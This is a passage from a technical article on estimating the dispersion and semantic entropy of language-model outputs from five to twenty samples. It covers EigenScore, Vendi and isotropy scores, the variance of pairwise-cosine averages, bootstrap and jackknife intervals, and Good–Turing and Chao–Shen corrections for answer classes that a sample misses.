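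Li and colleagues project the embeddings onto a few main directions before computing the determinant. They always used 20 texts per item, with 10 directions for detecting ambiguous questions and 20 for detecting fabricated answers. With 20 vectors in ten dimensions, at least ten eigenvalues are zero, and together these contribute −230. This doesn't affect rankings as long as every item has 20 texts. But with 15 texts the contribution would be −115, a much larger change than any plausible difference in dispersion would cause.

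*EigenScore* is a related measure that papers define in conflicting ways. In the original paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, define it as

(1/n) log det(Σ + 0.001 I),

where I is the identity matrix and Σ is an n × n matrix that they compute from the model's internal activations. It is thus the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, after adding 0.001 to each. Nguyen and colleagues instead describe EigenScore as the covariance trace, which is a sum of eigenvalues without logarithms.

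The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. The model whose ten answers split evenly between surgery and waiting has a covariance trace of 0.42, and so does the model that gives ten different recommendations with the same mean cosine of 0.53. The logarithm of the determinant is −20.9 for the first model and −5.1 for the second, because the first model's covariance matrix has many eigenvalues close to zero.

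A covariance matrix is normally computed by subtracting the average output from each output. Chen and colleagues call Σ a covariance matrix, but their formula instead subtracts the average of each output's own coordinates. This removes only one direction out of thousands and usually changes little. For vectors of length one, EigenScore is therefore close to the semantic volume divided by n, apart from the projection and the size of the added constant. The open-source library LM-Polygraph implements Chen and colleagues' formula in *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*.

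Dividing by n doesn't make the score independent of n. When every pair of outputs has a cosine of 0.8, the score falls from −1.00 for five outputs to −1.23 for ten and −1.38 for twenty. Subtracting the average output first makes one eigenvalue zero before the 0.001 is added, and the score then rises from −2.67 to −2.13 and −1.87 for the same sample sizes. Two implementations with the same name can therefore give scores that move in opposite directions as the number of samples grows.

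*OpenHalDet* uses base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones, which divides the values by about 2.3. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025), which covers models that also take images, notes that versions of semantic volume use different matrices. Anyone comparing published values therefore needs the formula as well as the score's name.

Phillips and colleagues instead find a few extreme points that roughly enclose the embeddings and measure the volume of the shape with these corners. Their score, *Geometric Volume*, is the logarithm of this volume, divided by the shape's number of dimensions, m. They object to the slanted box because its volume is m! times that of a simplex with the same edges. For m = 9, this factor is 362,880. But the factor is the same for every prompt with the same m, so removing it can't by itself change which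 of those prompts score highest.

The factor does matter if m changes. If every output in the example is a corner, Geometric Volume is −1.40 for five outputs, −2.10 for ten and −2.80 for twenty. Using a fixed number of corners avoids this fall, although a larger sample is still more likely to include an extreme output.

### Entropy and the effective number of answers

The semantic isotropy score uses the von Neumann entropy, which treats the same eigenvalues, divided by n, as probabilities. *The Vendi Score* (2022) takes the exponential of this entropy, following ecologists who measure diversity as an effective number of species. The Vendi score is 1 if all the outputs are identical and n if they are all at right angles to each other.

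The Vendi score, which is based on entropy, contains information that the mean pairwise cosine lacks. It is 2.4 for the model split between surgery and waiting, close to the number of kinds of answer that model gives (two), and 5.0 for the model with ten different recommendations.

The drawback is that entropy depends on n. For ten outputs with cosines of 0.8, the scaled eigenvalues are one of 0.82 and nine of 0.02. The entropy is

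−0.82 log 0.82 − 9 × 0.02 log 0.02 = 0.87.

The entropy of the eigenvalues is 0.66 with five outputs and 1.05 with twenty. The Vendi score, which is the exponential of this entropy, rises from 1.94 with five outputs to 2.38 with ten and 2.85 with twenty. In each set, the small eigenvalues together hold slightly less than a fifth of the total weight. Each new output adds another small eigenvalue, which divides this weight more finely and increases the entropy.

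Bhardwaj and colleagues divide by log n to compute the semantic isotropy score, which overcorrects in the example. The score falls from 0.41 for five outputs to 0.38 for ten and 0.35 for twenty. At n = 20, the cosines would have to drop from 0.80 to about 0.75 to raise the score back to 0.41. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew up to 20 responses per topic for one dataset and 10 for the other, so scores from the two are comparable only if both use the same number of responses per topic.

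The isotropy score stops measuring dispersion when the number of samples, n, is very large. The score divides the entropy of the eigenvalues by log n. Points in p dimensions have at most p non-zero eigenvalues, so the entropy can't exceed log p, while log n keeps growing. The score therefore approaches zero for every model, even one whose outputs cover the whole sphere evenly, and larger samples don't bring it closer to a meaningful true value.

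The undivided entropy has a true value, and small samples underestimate it on average. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) prove in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as n grows, whatever distribution the samples come from. This is because entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average. A set of ten outputs is an equal mixture of its ten subsets of nine, so its entropy is at least the average entropy of those subsets. Entropy over classes of answers has the same downward bias.

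Vendi scores can keep rising even with thousands of samples. Farnia and colleagues found that the scores for collections of images were still rising at 20,000 images when they used a similarity measure with no limit on the number of dimensions. With cosine similarity, the score levels off once the number of samples, n, is well above the number of dimensions, p. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, found that it had almost levelled off at 5,000 images for an encoder with 768 dimensions.

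They propose a truncated Vendi score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the remaining weight equally among them. For the set with cosines of 0.8, this score doesn't change with the number of outputs. With t = 5, five, ten or twenty outputs all give one eigenvalue of 0.84 and four of 0.04, so the score is 1.94.

Truncation doesn't help in the earlier example of two equally likely answers at right angles. The true entropy there is log 2, or 0.69, but the average entropy is only 0.58 with five samples and 0.64 with ten, because most sets of samples don't split evenly between the two answers. There are never more than two non-zero eigenvalues, so when t is 2 or more, no weight remains to divide and truncation changes nothing.

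The mathematical guarantee for the truncated score doesn't cover such small sets either, because at 95% confidence it requires at least 26 samples. Even with 26, the theorem behind it only limits the total error in the eigenvalues to about 2.1, which is too loose to be useful because the eigenvalues add up to 1.

A different version of the entropy is easier to correct. The *Rényi kernel entropy* score, or RKE, is one divided by the sum of the squared scaled eigenvalues. This sum equals the average squared cosine over all n² ordered pairs, again including each output with itself. If q is the mean squared cosine over distinct pairs, then

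RKE = 1 / (1/n + (1 − 1/n)q).

The expression in brackets has the same form as the formula for R², so the solution is again to leave out the self-pairs and report q, whose expected value doesn't depend on n. It also distinguishes the two models with a mean cosine of 0.53, since q is 0.42 for the one split between surgery and waiting and 0.28 for the one with ten recommendations. If an effective number is more convenient, 1/q gives 2.4 and 3.5. Taking the reciprocal brings back a small bias, so q is better for averages and comparisons.

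### Comparing sets of different sizes

The table gives the scores for sets in which every pairwise cosine is 0.8. A higher score means more dispersion for some measures and less for others, so the last column shows the apparent change in dispersion. Semantic volume is calculated without the projection, and EigenScore uses the original formula on embeddings of length one.

| Score | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | With more samples, the outputs look |
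|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine, c | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | the same |
| Mean squared cosine, q | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | the same |
| Resultant length | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | more dispersed |
| Fitted κ at p = 768 | 4,390 | 3,860 | 3,630 | more dispersed |
| Covariance trace | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | more dispersed |
| Radial Dispersion Score at p = 768 | 44 | 94 | 193 | more dispersed |
| Semantic volume | −5.0 | −12.4 | −27.8 | less dispersed |
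| EigenScore | −1.00 | −1.23 | −1.38 | less dispersed |
| Von Neumann entropy | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.05 | more dispersed |
| Vendi score | 1.94 | 2.38 | 2.85 | more dispersed |
| Semantic isotropy score | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 | less dispersed |

Only c and q can be compared directly across sample sizes. If a paper reports the resultant length or the covariance trace along with n, readers can convert either into c exactly. The determinants and the von Neumann entropy depend on all the eigenvalues, so they can't be converted into c.

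Anyone who has the outputs themselves can still compare these scores by making the sets the same size. To compare twenty old outputs with five new ones, they can draw many random subsets of five from the twenty, compute the score for each, and average the results. This average has the same expected value as the score of five fresh outputs from the old model. Ecologists call the method *rarefaction* and use it to compare the number of species at sites where they caught different numbers of animals. It works for every score in the table, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only five new outputs.

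A score that is comparable across sample sizes isn't necessarily the most sensitive one. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on artificial points and on sentences from Wikipedia. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how different the categories were, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. For all three kinds of variation, the Vendi score, RKE and a measure that uses a network of connections between the embeddings did better than the mean pairwise distance (1 − c for cosines), which Su and colleagues advise against using.

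Every dataset in the benchmark had 10,000 items in 10 to 50 categories. Because n was fixed, the drift in the table can't appear, and self-pairs hardly matter at that size. Ten outputs can't cover 50 categories, so the ranking of the measures may be different for a monitor. Still, the result for RKE is a good reason to report q as well as c. With cosine similarity, RKE depends only on q and n, and q and c are both computed from the same 45 cosines.

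## How precise is an estimate from five, ten or twenty samples?

The mean pairwise cosine c is unbiased, but its estimate from a single set of outputs can be well above or below the true value. Its typical error depends on how the pairs overlap, since one unusual output among ten changes nine of the 45 cosines.

### The variance of an average over pairs

Statisticians call an average over all pairs a *U-statistic*, and Wassily Hoeffding published the basic theory in 1948. The variance of c is

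4(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)) · ζ₁ + 2/(n(n − 1)) · ζ₂.

Here ζ₂ is the variance of the cosine between two new outputs. Each output also has an average cosine with all the outputs the model could produce, which is higher for a typical output than for an odd one. The variance of this average across outputs is ζ₁.

The formula comes from counting pairs. With ten outputs, each pair shares one output with 16 other pairs and no output with the remaining 28. Pairs that share no output are independent, while two pairs that share one have covariance ζ₁. The variance of the average is therefore (ζ₂ + 16ζ₁)/45. For n outputs, 2(n − 2) replaces 16 and n(n − 1)/2 replaces 45.

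If the outputs are uniform on the sphere, no output is more typical than another, so ζ₁ is zero. Only the second term remains, and since ζ₂ = 1/p, the standard deviation is √(2/(n(n − 1)p)). It shrinks roughly as 1/n, so the earlier values for p = 768 more than halved each time n doubled.

Ordinary outputs usually include typical and less typical answers, so ζ₁ is above zero. The first term is then about 4ζ₁/n and soon dominates. The error therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many outputs.

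*Sharp upper and lower bounds on the variance of U-statistics* (Nikoo, Zhang and Leung, 2026) gives bounds that match Hoeffding's for averages over pairs. The variance of c is at least 4ζ₁/n and at most 2ζ₂/n, which is the variance of an average of n/2 independent cosines. Ten outputs therefore always estimate c at least as precisely as five independent pairs would, and they match the precision of 45 independent pairs only if ζ₁ is zero.

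### A model with two behaviours

Suppose a model does one thing 80% of the time and another thing 20% of the time. Two outputs have a cosine of 0.9 if they show the same behaviour and 0.5 if they don't. Two new outputs match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the true mean is

0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.772.

An output of the common kind has an average cosine of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 with other outputs, and one of the rare kind has an average of 0.58. These averages have variance ζ₁ = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.24² = 0.0092, and a single cosine has variance ζ₂ = 0.68 × 0.32 × 0.4² = 0.0348. Putting both variances into the formula gives the third column of the table.

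| n | Pairs | Standard deviation of c | If all pairs were independent | Independent pairs with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.059 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.064 | 0.028 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 18 |

These errors are large compared with the differences that c is meant to detect. With the same two cosines, a model with only one behaviour has a true mean of 0.9 and one that splits evenly between two has 0.7, so the whole range is 0.2 wide. With five samples, the standard deviation is almost half that range. With ten, an interval of two standard deviations either side is 0.25 wide, which is wider than the range. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.02 would take about 93 samples.

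In a third of all sets of five samples, every output matches, so c is 0.90, the same value as for a model that always gives that output.

An encoder with more dimensions doesn't help, because the error comes from how many outputs happen to show each behaviour, which doesn't depend on p. A more realistic example would let the wording vary within each behaviour, in random directions at right angles to the two behaviours' average embeddings. At p = 768, this variation adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.004 to each cosine. Going to 3,072 dimensions would halve that noise, but the standard deviation of c for ten samples would still be 0.064. For uniform points, the same increase in dimensions would halve the error.

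The split between the behaviours matters much more. If the split is even, both kinds of output have an average cosine of 0.7, so ζ₁ is zero again and the standard deviation for ten samples is 0.030. The 80–20 split is close to the worst case for two behaviours, which is about 85–15 and gives a standard deviation of 0.065.

A few samples can easily look more consistent than the model is. In *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) asked gpt-5-mini for 4,560 facts about 30 food ingredients, 50 times each. They then applied a stopping rule that accepts a fact as soon as its agreement score reaches 0.90, at any point from the fifth response to the twentieth. The rule would have accepted 2,937 facts, but for 619 of them (21%) the score computed from all 50 responses was below 0.90. For prices, the share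 was 43.5%.

Their score measures agreement between numbers or categories, not cosines, but the problem is similar. For a yes-or-no fact, the rule accepts after five responses only if all five agree, yet a model that answers yes 80% of the time passes that check about a third of the time. Checking again after every response makes false passes more likely, because an unstable fact can be checked up to 16 times. Some of the 619 facts probably also had a true score near 0.90, so small changes could move them across the threshold.

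### Estimating the error from the same outputs

ζ₁ and ζ₂ are unknown, so a monitor has to estimate the error of c from the outputs it has. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland, 2019) shows how to do this without bias for a related statistic that compares two distributions. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) extends the method to two sets of different sizes, such as five new outputs and twenty old ones.

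To estimate the variance of c, the method multiplies the cosines of two pairs that have no output in common, averages this product over all such combinations, and subtracts the average from c². The two cosines in each product are independent, so the product's expected value is the square of the true mean cosine. The expected value of c² is larger than that square by exactly the variance of c. The method needs at least four outputs, because two pairs with no output in common contain four.

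An unbiased variance estimate is right on average, but with five outputs a single estimate can be far off. In the example the true variance is 0.0090, but the estimate is 0 if all five outputs match, 0.0256 if they split four to one, and −0.0064 if they split three to two. A variance can't be negative, but an unbiased method can't always avoid a negative estimate. *U-centering as subset ANOVA* (2026) reports that, even for a two-valued variable, no unbiased estimate of the first-order part of the variance (the part that comes from ζ₁) can avoid sometimes being negative.

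The *jackknife* avoids negative variance estimates. It leaves out each output in turn, recomputes c, and measures how much the results vary. The squared standard error is (n − 1)/n times the sum of the squared deviations from the mean of those results. For five outputs that split four to one, c is 0.90 when the odd output is left out and 0.70 when any one of the others is, so the standard error is 0.16. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of c.

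### Why the bootstrap makes outputs look too similar

The *bootstrap* treats the sample as the whole distribution. It draws n outputs from the set with replacement, computes c for the new set, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) recommends 10,000 repetitions for routine use.

Sampling with replacement nearly always picks some outputs more than once, and two copies of an output have a cosine of 1. Any two draws pick the same output with probability 1/n, and otherwise their expected cosine is c. The resampled values therefore average

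1/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

This is the same formula as for the squared resultant length, because copies have the same effect as pairing an output with itself. If c is 0.5, the resampled values for ten outputs average 0.55, and resampling more times doesn't remove the error. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* gives an example in which an ordinary variance was 1.95 and its bootstrap average was 1.76, about nine tenths as large. Resampling ten outputs also shrinks 1 − c to nine tenths of its value, on average.

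The correction is to leave out every pair made of two copies of the same sample and average the remaining cosines. By symmetry, the resampled values then average exactly c. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) uses this correction when resampling the conditions of neuroscience experiments, and its simulations confirm that it gives a good estimate of how much results vary.

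*Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, a guide to comparing people's brain activity while they watch or hear the same thing, also recommends leaving out the copies. It advises against resampling the pairs, because that ignores their overlap. In the two-behaviour example with ten samples, resampling the 45 cosines would typically give a standard error near 0.03, when the true value is 0.064. The median correlation, which the guide recommends over the mean, would be a poor choice here because 68% of pairs have a cosine of 0.9, so the true median is also 0.9 and gives no sign of the second behaviour.

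### Intervals from five samples

A third way to get an interval is to simulate from a model of the outputs. Suppose we know from reference sets that the cosine is 0.9 within a behaviour and 0.5 between behaviours, and the only unknown is what share of outputs shows each behaviour.

1. For every split from 100–0 to 50–50, simulate many sets of n outputs and compute c for each.
2. Rule out a split if at most 2.5% of its simulated values are as low as the observed c, or at most 2.5% are as high.
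3. Compute the true mean for each remaining split. The lowest and highest of these means are the ends of the interval.

The table shows all three kinds of 95% interval for every possible set of five outputs in the example. The true mean is 0.772.

| Split of the five outputs | Share of sets | c | Jackknife | Bootstrap without copies | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 33% | 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
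| 4–1 | 42% | 0.74 | 0.43 to 1.05 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 3–2 | 26% | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.79 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.86 |

If all five outputs match, the jackknife and the bootstrap estimate zero variance, so their intervals have no width. Both therefore miss the true mean in a third of sets, instead of the intended 5%. Their other intervals include values that no mixture of these two behaviours can have, and one interval extends above 1.

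Both intervals become more reliable with more samples, but slowly. In this example, the jackknife interval contains the true mean in 77% of sets of ten and 84% of sets of twenty, and the corrected bootstrap interval contains it in 87% and 90%. The jackknife also gives a standard error of zero when ten samples split five to five, because leaving out any one of them gives the same c, even though such a set is as mixed as possible.

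If the assumptions are right, the simulated intervals contain the true mean at least 95% of the time, even with five samples. But with five samples the intervals are nearly as wide as the whole range from 0.7 to 0.9, so they rule out almost no values. Ten matching outputs would narrow the interval to between 0.73 and 0.90. The 95% coverage is no longer guaranteed if the model has a third behaviour or the cosines from the reference sets are wrong. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* also suggests making extra assumptions, such as a particular family of distributions, when samples are very small.

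Hoeffding also proved a bound that does not assume a particular distribution. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* states it for averages over pairs whose values lie in a range of width 1. The probability that such an average differs from its true value by more than t is at most 2exp(−2mt²), where m is half the number of samples, rounded down. For cosines between 0.5 and 0.9, this gives a 95% interval of c ± 0.38 with five samples and c ± 0.24 with ten. Both intervals are wider than the range of possible true means, which is 0.4.

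### When samples influence each other

The variance formula and all these intervals assume that the outputs are independent. Separate calls to a model can be independent draws from its output distribution even when they share mistakes, which Izzard and colleagues attribute to shared weights and training data. Such mistakes are part of that distribution, so they don't affect the variance formula.

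Caching does break independence, because some software stores responses and returns the stored text when it receives the same request again. Suppose ten outputs are really five, each returned twice. Five of the 45 pairs are then copies with a cosine of 1, so c averages (5 + 40 × 0.772)/45 = 0.797 in the example instead of 0.772. The standard deviation of c is 0.084, well above the 0.064 for ten independent outputs.

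Ten calls with the same random seed may return ten identical texts, however varied the model's answers usually are, because the seed determines the random numbers used to choose each token. Giving each call its own seed, such as 1 to 10, avoids this for a single prompt. But if every prompt uses the same ten seeds, the errors for different prompts may be correlated, and averaging over prompts then removes less of the error.

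In a conversation, each answer can depend on the earlier ones. Suppose the two-behaviour model repeats its previous behaviour half the time and otherwise chooses afresh with the usual 80–20 probabilities. Ten turns then have an average c of 0.795, and the share of turns with the rare behaviour varies as much as it would in about four independent outputs. If a user asks for a different answer each time, the bias can go the other way, because the model may avoid repeating itself.

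Separate calls keep earlier turns from influencing later samples. Collecting several batches and comparing the cosines within batches with those between batches can reveal other dependence between samples. If outputs from the same batch are more similar on average, something other than the prompt and the fixed settings links them. Identical long texts are a simpler warning sign, since a model sampling at a normal temperature rarely writes the same 200 words twice.

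### Averaging over many prompts

Averaging over many prompts can largely cancel the errors when the question is about a model in general. Suppose a monitor draws ten samples for each of 200 prompts, and c has a standard deviation of 0.064 for each prompt. The average of the 200 values then has a standard error of 0.064/√200 = 0.0045, or about ±0.009 at the 95% level. Each prompt's own value is still uncertain by about ±0.125.

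Averaging over prompts reduces random error but not bias. In the two-behaviour example with ten samples, the squared resultant length is too high by 0.023 on average. Averaging it over 200 prompts would leave that bias unchanged, at five times the standard error of the average.

The standard error of 0.0045 applies to the average over these particular 200 prompts. If they are meant to represent all the prompts users might write, the choice of prompts adds to the error. Suppose the true means differ between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.08. The measured values then have a variance of 0.08² + 0.064² = 0.0105, and the standard error of their average is √(0.0105/200) = 0.0072. In practice, one can estimate this standard error by dividing the sample variance of the 200 measured values by 200 and taking the square root. The overlap between pairs does not invalidate this estimate, because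 each prompt contributes a single number and the prompts are independent.

A bootstrap over prompts should resample whole prompts, each with its ten outputs. The differences between the prompts' measured values already include the sampling noise, so resampling the outputs within each prompt as well would count that noise about twice. Schütt and colleagues similarly found that when every subject in an experiment sees the same stimuli, resampling both subjects and stimuli counts the noise three times.

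Adding prompts usually improves an estimate of the general average more than adding samples per prompt. With the same numbers and a budget of 2,000 outputs, the standard error is 0.0091 for 100 prompts with twenty samples each, 0.0072 for 200 prompts with ten, and 0.0062 for 400 prompts with five. It is lowest, at about 0.0060, with three or four samples per prompt.

Pooling also helps with the unbiased variance estimates, which are too erratic to use for one prompt. Their average over 200 prompts is fairly accurate if the negative values are included. Subtracting this average, about 0.0041, from the variance of the measured values, 0.0105, leaves 0.0064. The square root of that, 0.08, is the standard deviation of the true means.

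About 61% of the variance between measured values is real, and the rest is noise. We can therefore improve the estimate for a single prompt by moving its value 39% of the way towards the overall average, which reduces the typical error from 0.064 to about 0.050. For example, if the average is 0.77 and one prompt has a c of 0.60, the adjusted value is 0.67.

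## How many kinds of behaviour does a small sample miss?

Moving an estimate towards the average of many prompts can reduce its noise, but it can't recover a behaviour that none of the outputs showed. If a behaviour appears in each output with probability q, it is absent from all n independent outputs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 10%, a sample of five misses the behaviour with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

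| Probability of the behaviour | Missed by 5 samples | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

No encoder or score can detect a behaviour that is missing from the sample, so the only remedy is more samples. A monitor needs 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that has a 10% probability, and 299 if the probability is 1%.

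The same formula shows how little agreement proves. Suppose all n outputs agree, and let q now be the probability that the next output would be anything else. The chance of such agreement is (1 − q)ⁿ. We can reject every q for which this chance is below 5%, and the largest q that remains is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When all the sampled answers match, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a different answer is 45% for five samples, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty. Ten matching answers are therefore compatible with a model that answers differently a quarter of the time.

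The bound also holds for any single behaviour that we name in advance and don't see, even if the outputs differ in other ways, but it does not hold for the combined probability of everything the set misses. Suppose a model gives one answer half the time and ten other answers 5% of the time each. A set of ten samples misses each of the others with probability 60%, so on average it misses six, with a combined probability of 30%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) considers classes of answers whose probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With only five such classes, ten samples miss one on average.

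### Semantic entropy from a few samples

*Semantic entropy* is the most widely used score based on classes of answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. It became well known in 2024 through a *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one of their examples, a model sometimes names KRAS G12C as the target of the drug sotorasib, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

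Two outputs belong to the same class if each implies the other in the context of the question. If P(c) is the probability that an output falls in class c, the semantic entropy is

−Σ P(c) log P(c).

It is 0 if every output has the same meaning and log K if there are K equally likely meanings. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

The probability-based form of the score estimates P(c) by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled texts in each class, then rescaling the totals to sum to one. The count-based form, or *discrete semantic entropy*, uses the share of samples in each class, so it also works when the model's token probabilities aren't available.

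The first form uses more information, but a long text has a tiny probability, so Farquhar and colleagues replace the probability of each text with an average per token, which removes most of the differences between texts. For example, two 20-token answers with probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ get weights of 0.63 and 0.50. McCabe and colleagues found that the two forms gave almost identical class probabilities on average for every model and dataset.

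Both forms are plug-in estimates, which treat the sample as if it were the whole distribution. They assign zero probability to unseen classes and too much in total to the seen ones, so they underestimate entropy on average. With K classes and n samples, the shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats if n is large enough. For ten equally likely classes and ten samples, the true entropy is 2.30 nats and the plug-in estimate averages 1.77.

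The estimate also can't exceed log n, because n outputs fall into at most n classes. The earlier model with 100 fixed answers has an entropy of 4.61 nats, but a plug-in estimate from ten outputs can't be above 2.30.

### Estimating the probability of unseen classes

Ecologists face the same problem when a net of insects doesn't contain every species at a site. Their usual solution starts from the *coverage* of the sample, which is the probability that the next output belongs to a class already seen. I. J. Good published the classic estimate in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of classes that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

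C = 1 − f₁/n.

We can see why this works by setting aside one of ten outputs. It is new compared with the other nine only if none of them shares its class. If we do this for each output in turn, the share that are new is f₁/10. This is an unbiased estimate of the total probability of the classes that nine samples miss, so it slightly overestimates the figure for ten. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that, for n samples, this bias is at most 1/n.

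Chao and Shen used this coverage in 2003 to correct the entropy. Suppose ten outputs fall into four classes with 6, 2, 1 and 1 members. The plug-in entropy is 1.09 nats. The correction works as follows:

1. Two classes appear once, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.
2. Multiply the observed shares by 0.8. The classes now have probabilities of 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08, which leaves 0.2 for unseen classes.
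3. Compute −p log p for each class. The results are 0.352, 0.293, 0.202 and 0.202.
4. Divide each result by 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, the probability that a class of that size appears in a set of ten at all. These probabilities are 1.00, 0.83, 0.57 and 0.57.
5. Add up the four results. The corrected entropy is 1.42 nats.

The fourth step compensates for classes that didn't appear. A class with a probability of 0.08 appears in only 57% of sets, so for every such class in the sample, there are probably others of that size that the sample missed. This step accounts for most of the correction here, since the total would still be 1.37 without the coverage adjustment in the second step.

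The correction fails when the outputs all agree or all differ. If all ten outputs agree, no class appears exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the corrected entropy is 0, the same as the plug-in estimate. Yet the model may answer differently up to 26% of the time.

If all ten answers differ, the estimated coverage is 0 and the formula requires dividing 0 × log 0 by 0. The software library that McCabe and Huang use avoids this by counting one fewer singleton, which makes the coverage 0.1 and the entropy 4.82 nats. Every set of ten different answers then gets an estimate of 4.82, whether the model has 20 possible answers or 20,000. This estimate happens to be close to the true value of 4.61 for the model with 100 fixed answers.

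### From coverage to a number of classes

McCabe and colleagues tried to fix the second failure with a *hybrid* estimator, which first estimates how many classes exist. One way to estimate this is to divide the number of classes in the sample by the Good–Turing coverage, which gives 4/0.8 = 5 in the example.

A second estimate uses how closely the outputs are related. A small language model estimates the probability that one output implies another, and the average over both directions is the strength of the link between them. The normalised Laplacian matrix of the resulting network has one eigenvalue of zero for every group of outputs with no links to the rest. The estimate, *U_EigV*, is the sum of 1 − λ over all eigenvalues λ below 1. A fully separate group therefore adds one to the total, and a loosely connected group adds a fraction.

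The hybrid takes the larger of the two estimates, or U_EigV alone if all outputs differ. It then divides k by that estimate and uses the quotient as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula. In the example, the entropy is still 1.42 if U_EigV is below 5. If U_EigV is 6, the coverage falls to 0.67, but the entropy rises only to 1.45.

This makes the formula usable when all outputs differ, but the hybrid still estimates at most ten classes for ten different outputs, as if the sample had missed none. This is because no eigenvalue is negative, so U_EigV can't exceed n. The entropy estimate is still about 3.5 to 3.7 nats for any U_EigV between 2 and 10, because of the division in the fourth step.

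Dividing k by the coverage can also greatly underestimate the number of classes. Good–Turing estimates the total *probability* of the seen classes, while McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the share of all classes that the sample contains. The two are equal if all classes are equally likely, but they can be very different otherwise. Suppose one answer has a probability of 90% and 100 others have 0.1% each. A typical sample of ten has nine copies of the common answer and one rare answer. The estimated coverage is 0.9, which is almost exactly right as a probability, but the sample contains only 2% of the classes. Dividing k by the coverage therefore gives an estimate of 2/0.9 = 2.2 classes, when the true number is 101.

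Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, propose a softer combination called SHADE. Its coverage estimate also uses f₂, the number of classes that appear twice:

C = 1 − (1 − 2.08/n^0.7) f₁/n − 4.1 f₂/n^1.7.

For the counts 6, 2, 1 and 1, the estimated coverage is again 0.80. When all ten outputs differ, it is 0.41 instead of 0, which gives an estimate of 24 classes. SHADE also computes a count from the network of outputs, this time by adding up e^(−βλ) over all eigenvalues λ, where β is a constant chosen on development data. It takes a weighted average of the two counts when coverage is high and a smooth version of their maximum when coverage is low, because undercounting is then the greater risk.

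### How much the corrections help

McCabe and colleagues tested the hybrid on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They estimated the semantic entropy from ten samples and compared it with the probability-based entropy from 100 samples. The table shows the mean squared errors for Gemma-2, which has 9 billion parameters.

| Questions | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
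|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (Wikipedia) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| POTATO (several correct answers) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but its errors are still large. A mean squared error of 0.78 corresponds to a typical error of 0.88 nats, which puts the effective number of answers (the exponential of the entropy) off by a factor of about 2.4.

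The reference value is also an estimate, calculated with the plug-in method from 100 samples, which have a 37% chance of missing a behaviour with a probability of 1%. McCabe and colleagues defend using 100 samples by showing that later samples add little information about the distribution of classes. That is a fair argument about entropy, because very rare classes contribute little to it, but it doesn't show that the 100 samples contain every class.

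The corrections can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, so the true entropy is 0.06 nats. The rare answer appears in about one set in ten, usually once. When it appears once, the plug-in entropy is 0.33, and the Chao–Shen correction raises it to 0.53 because it counts an answer seen once as evidence of more unseen classes. McCabe and colleagues found three POTATO questions where the early appearance of a rare class inflated the hybrid estimate in this way.

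Simulations avoid the problem of an uncertain reference, because the true entropy is known. McCabe and Huang simulated 72 distributions with 2 to 50 classes to test their own method, SENECA. It looks for a missing probability m that is consistent with itself:

1. Guess a value for m. Multiply the observed shares by 1 − m, and divide m equally among an estimated number of unseen classes.
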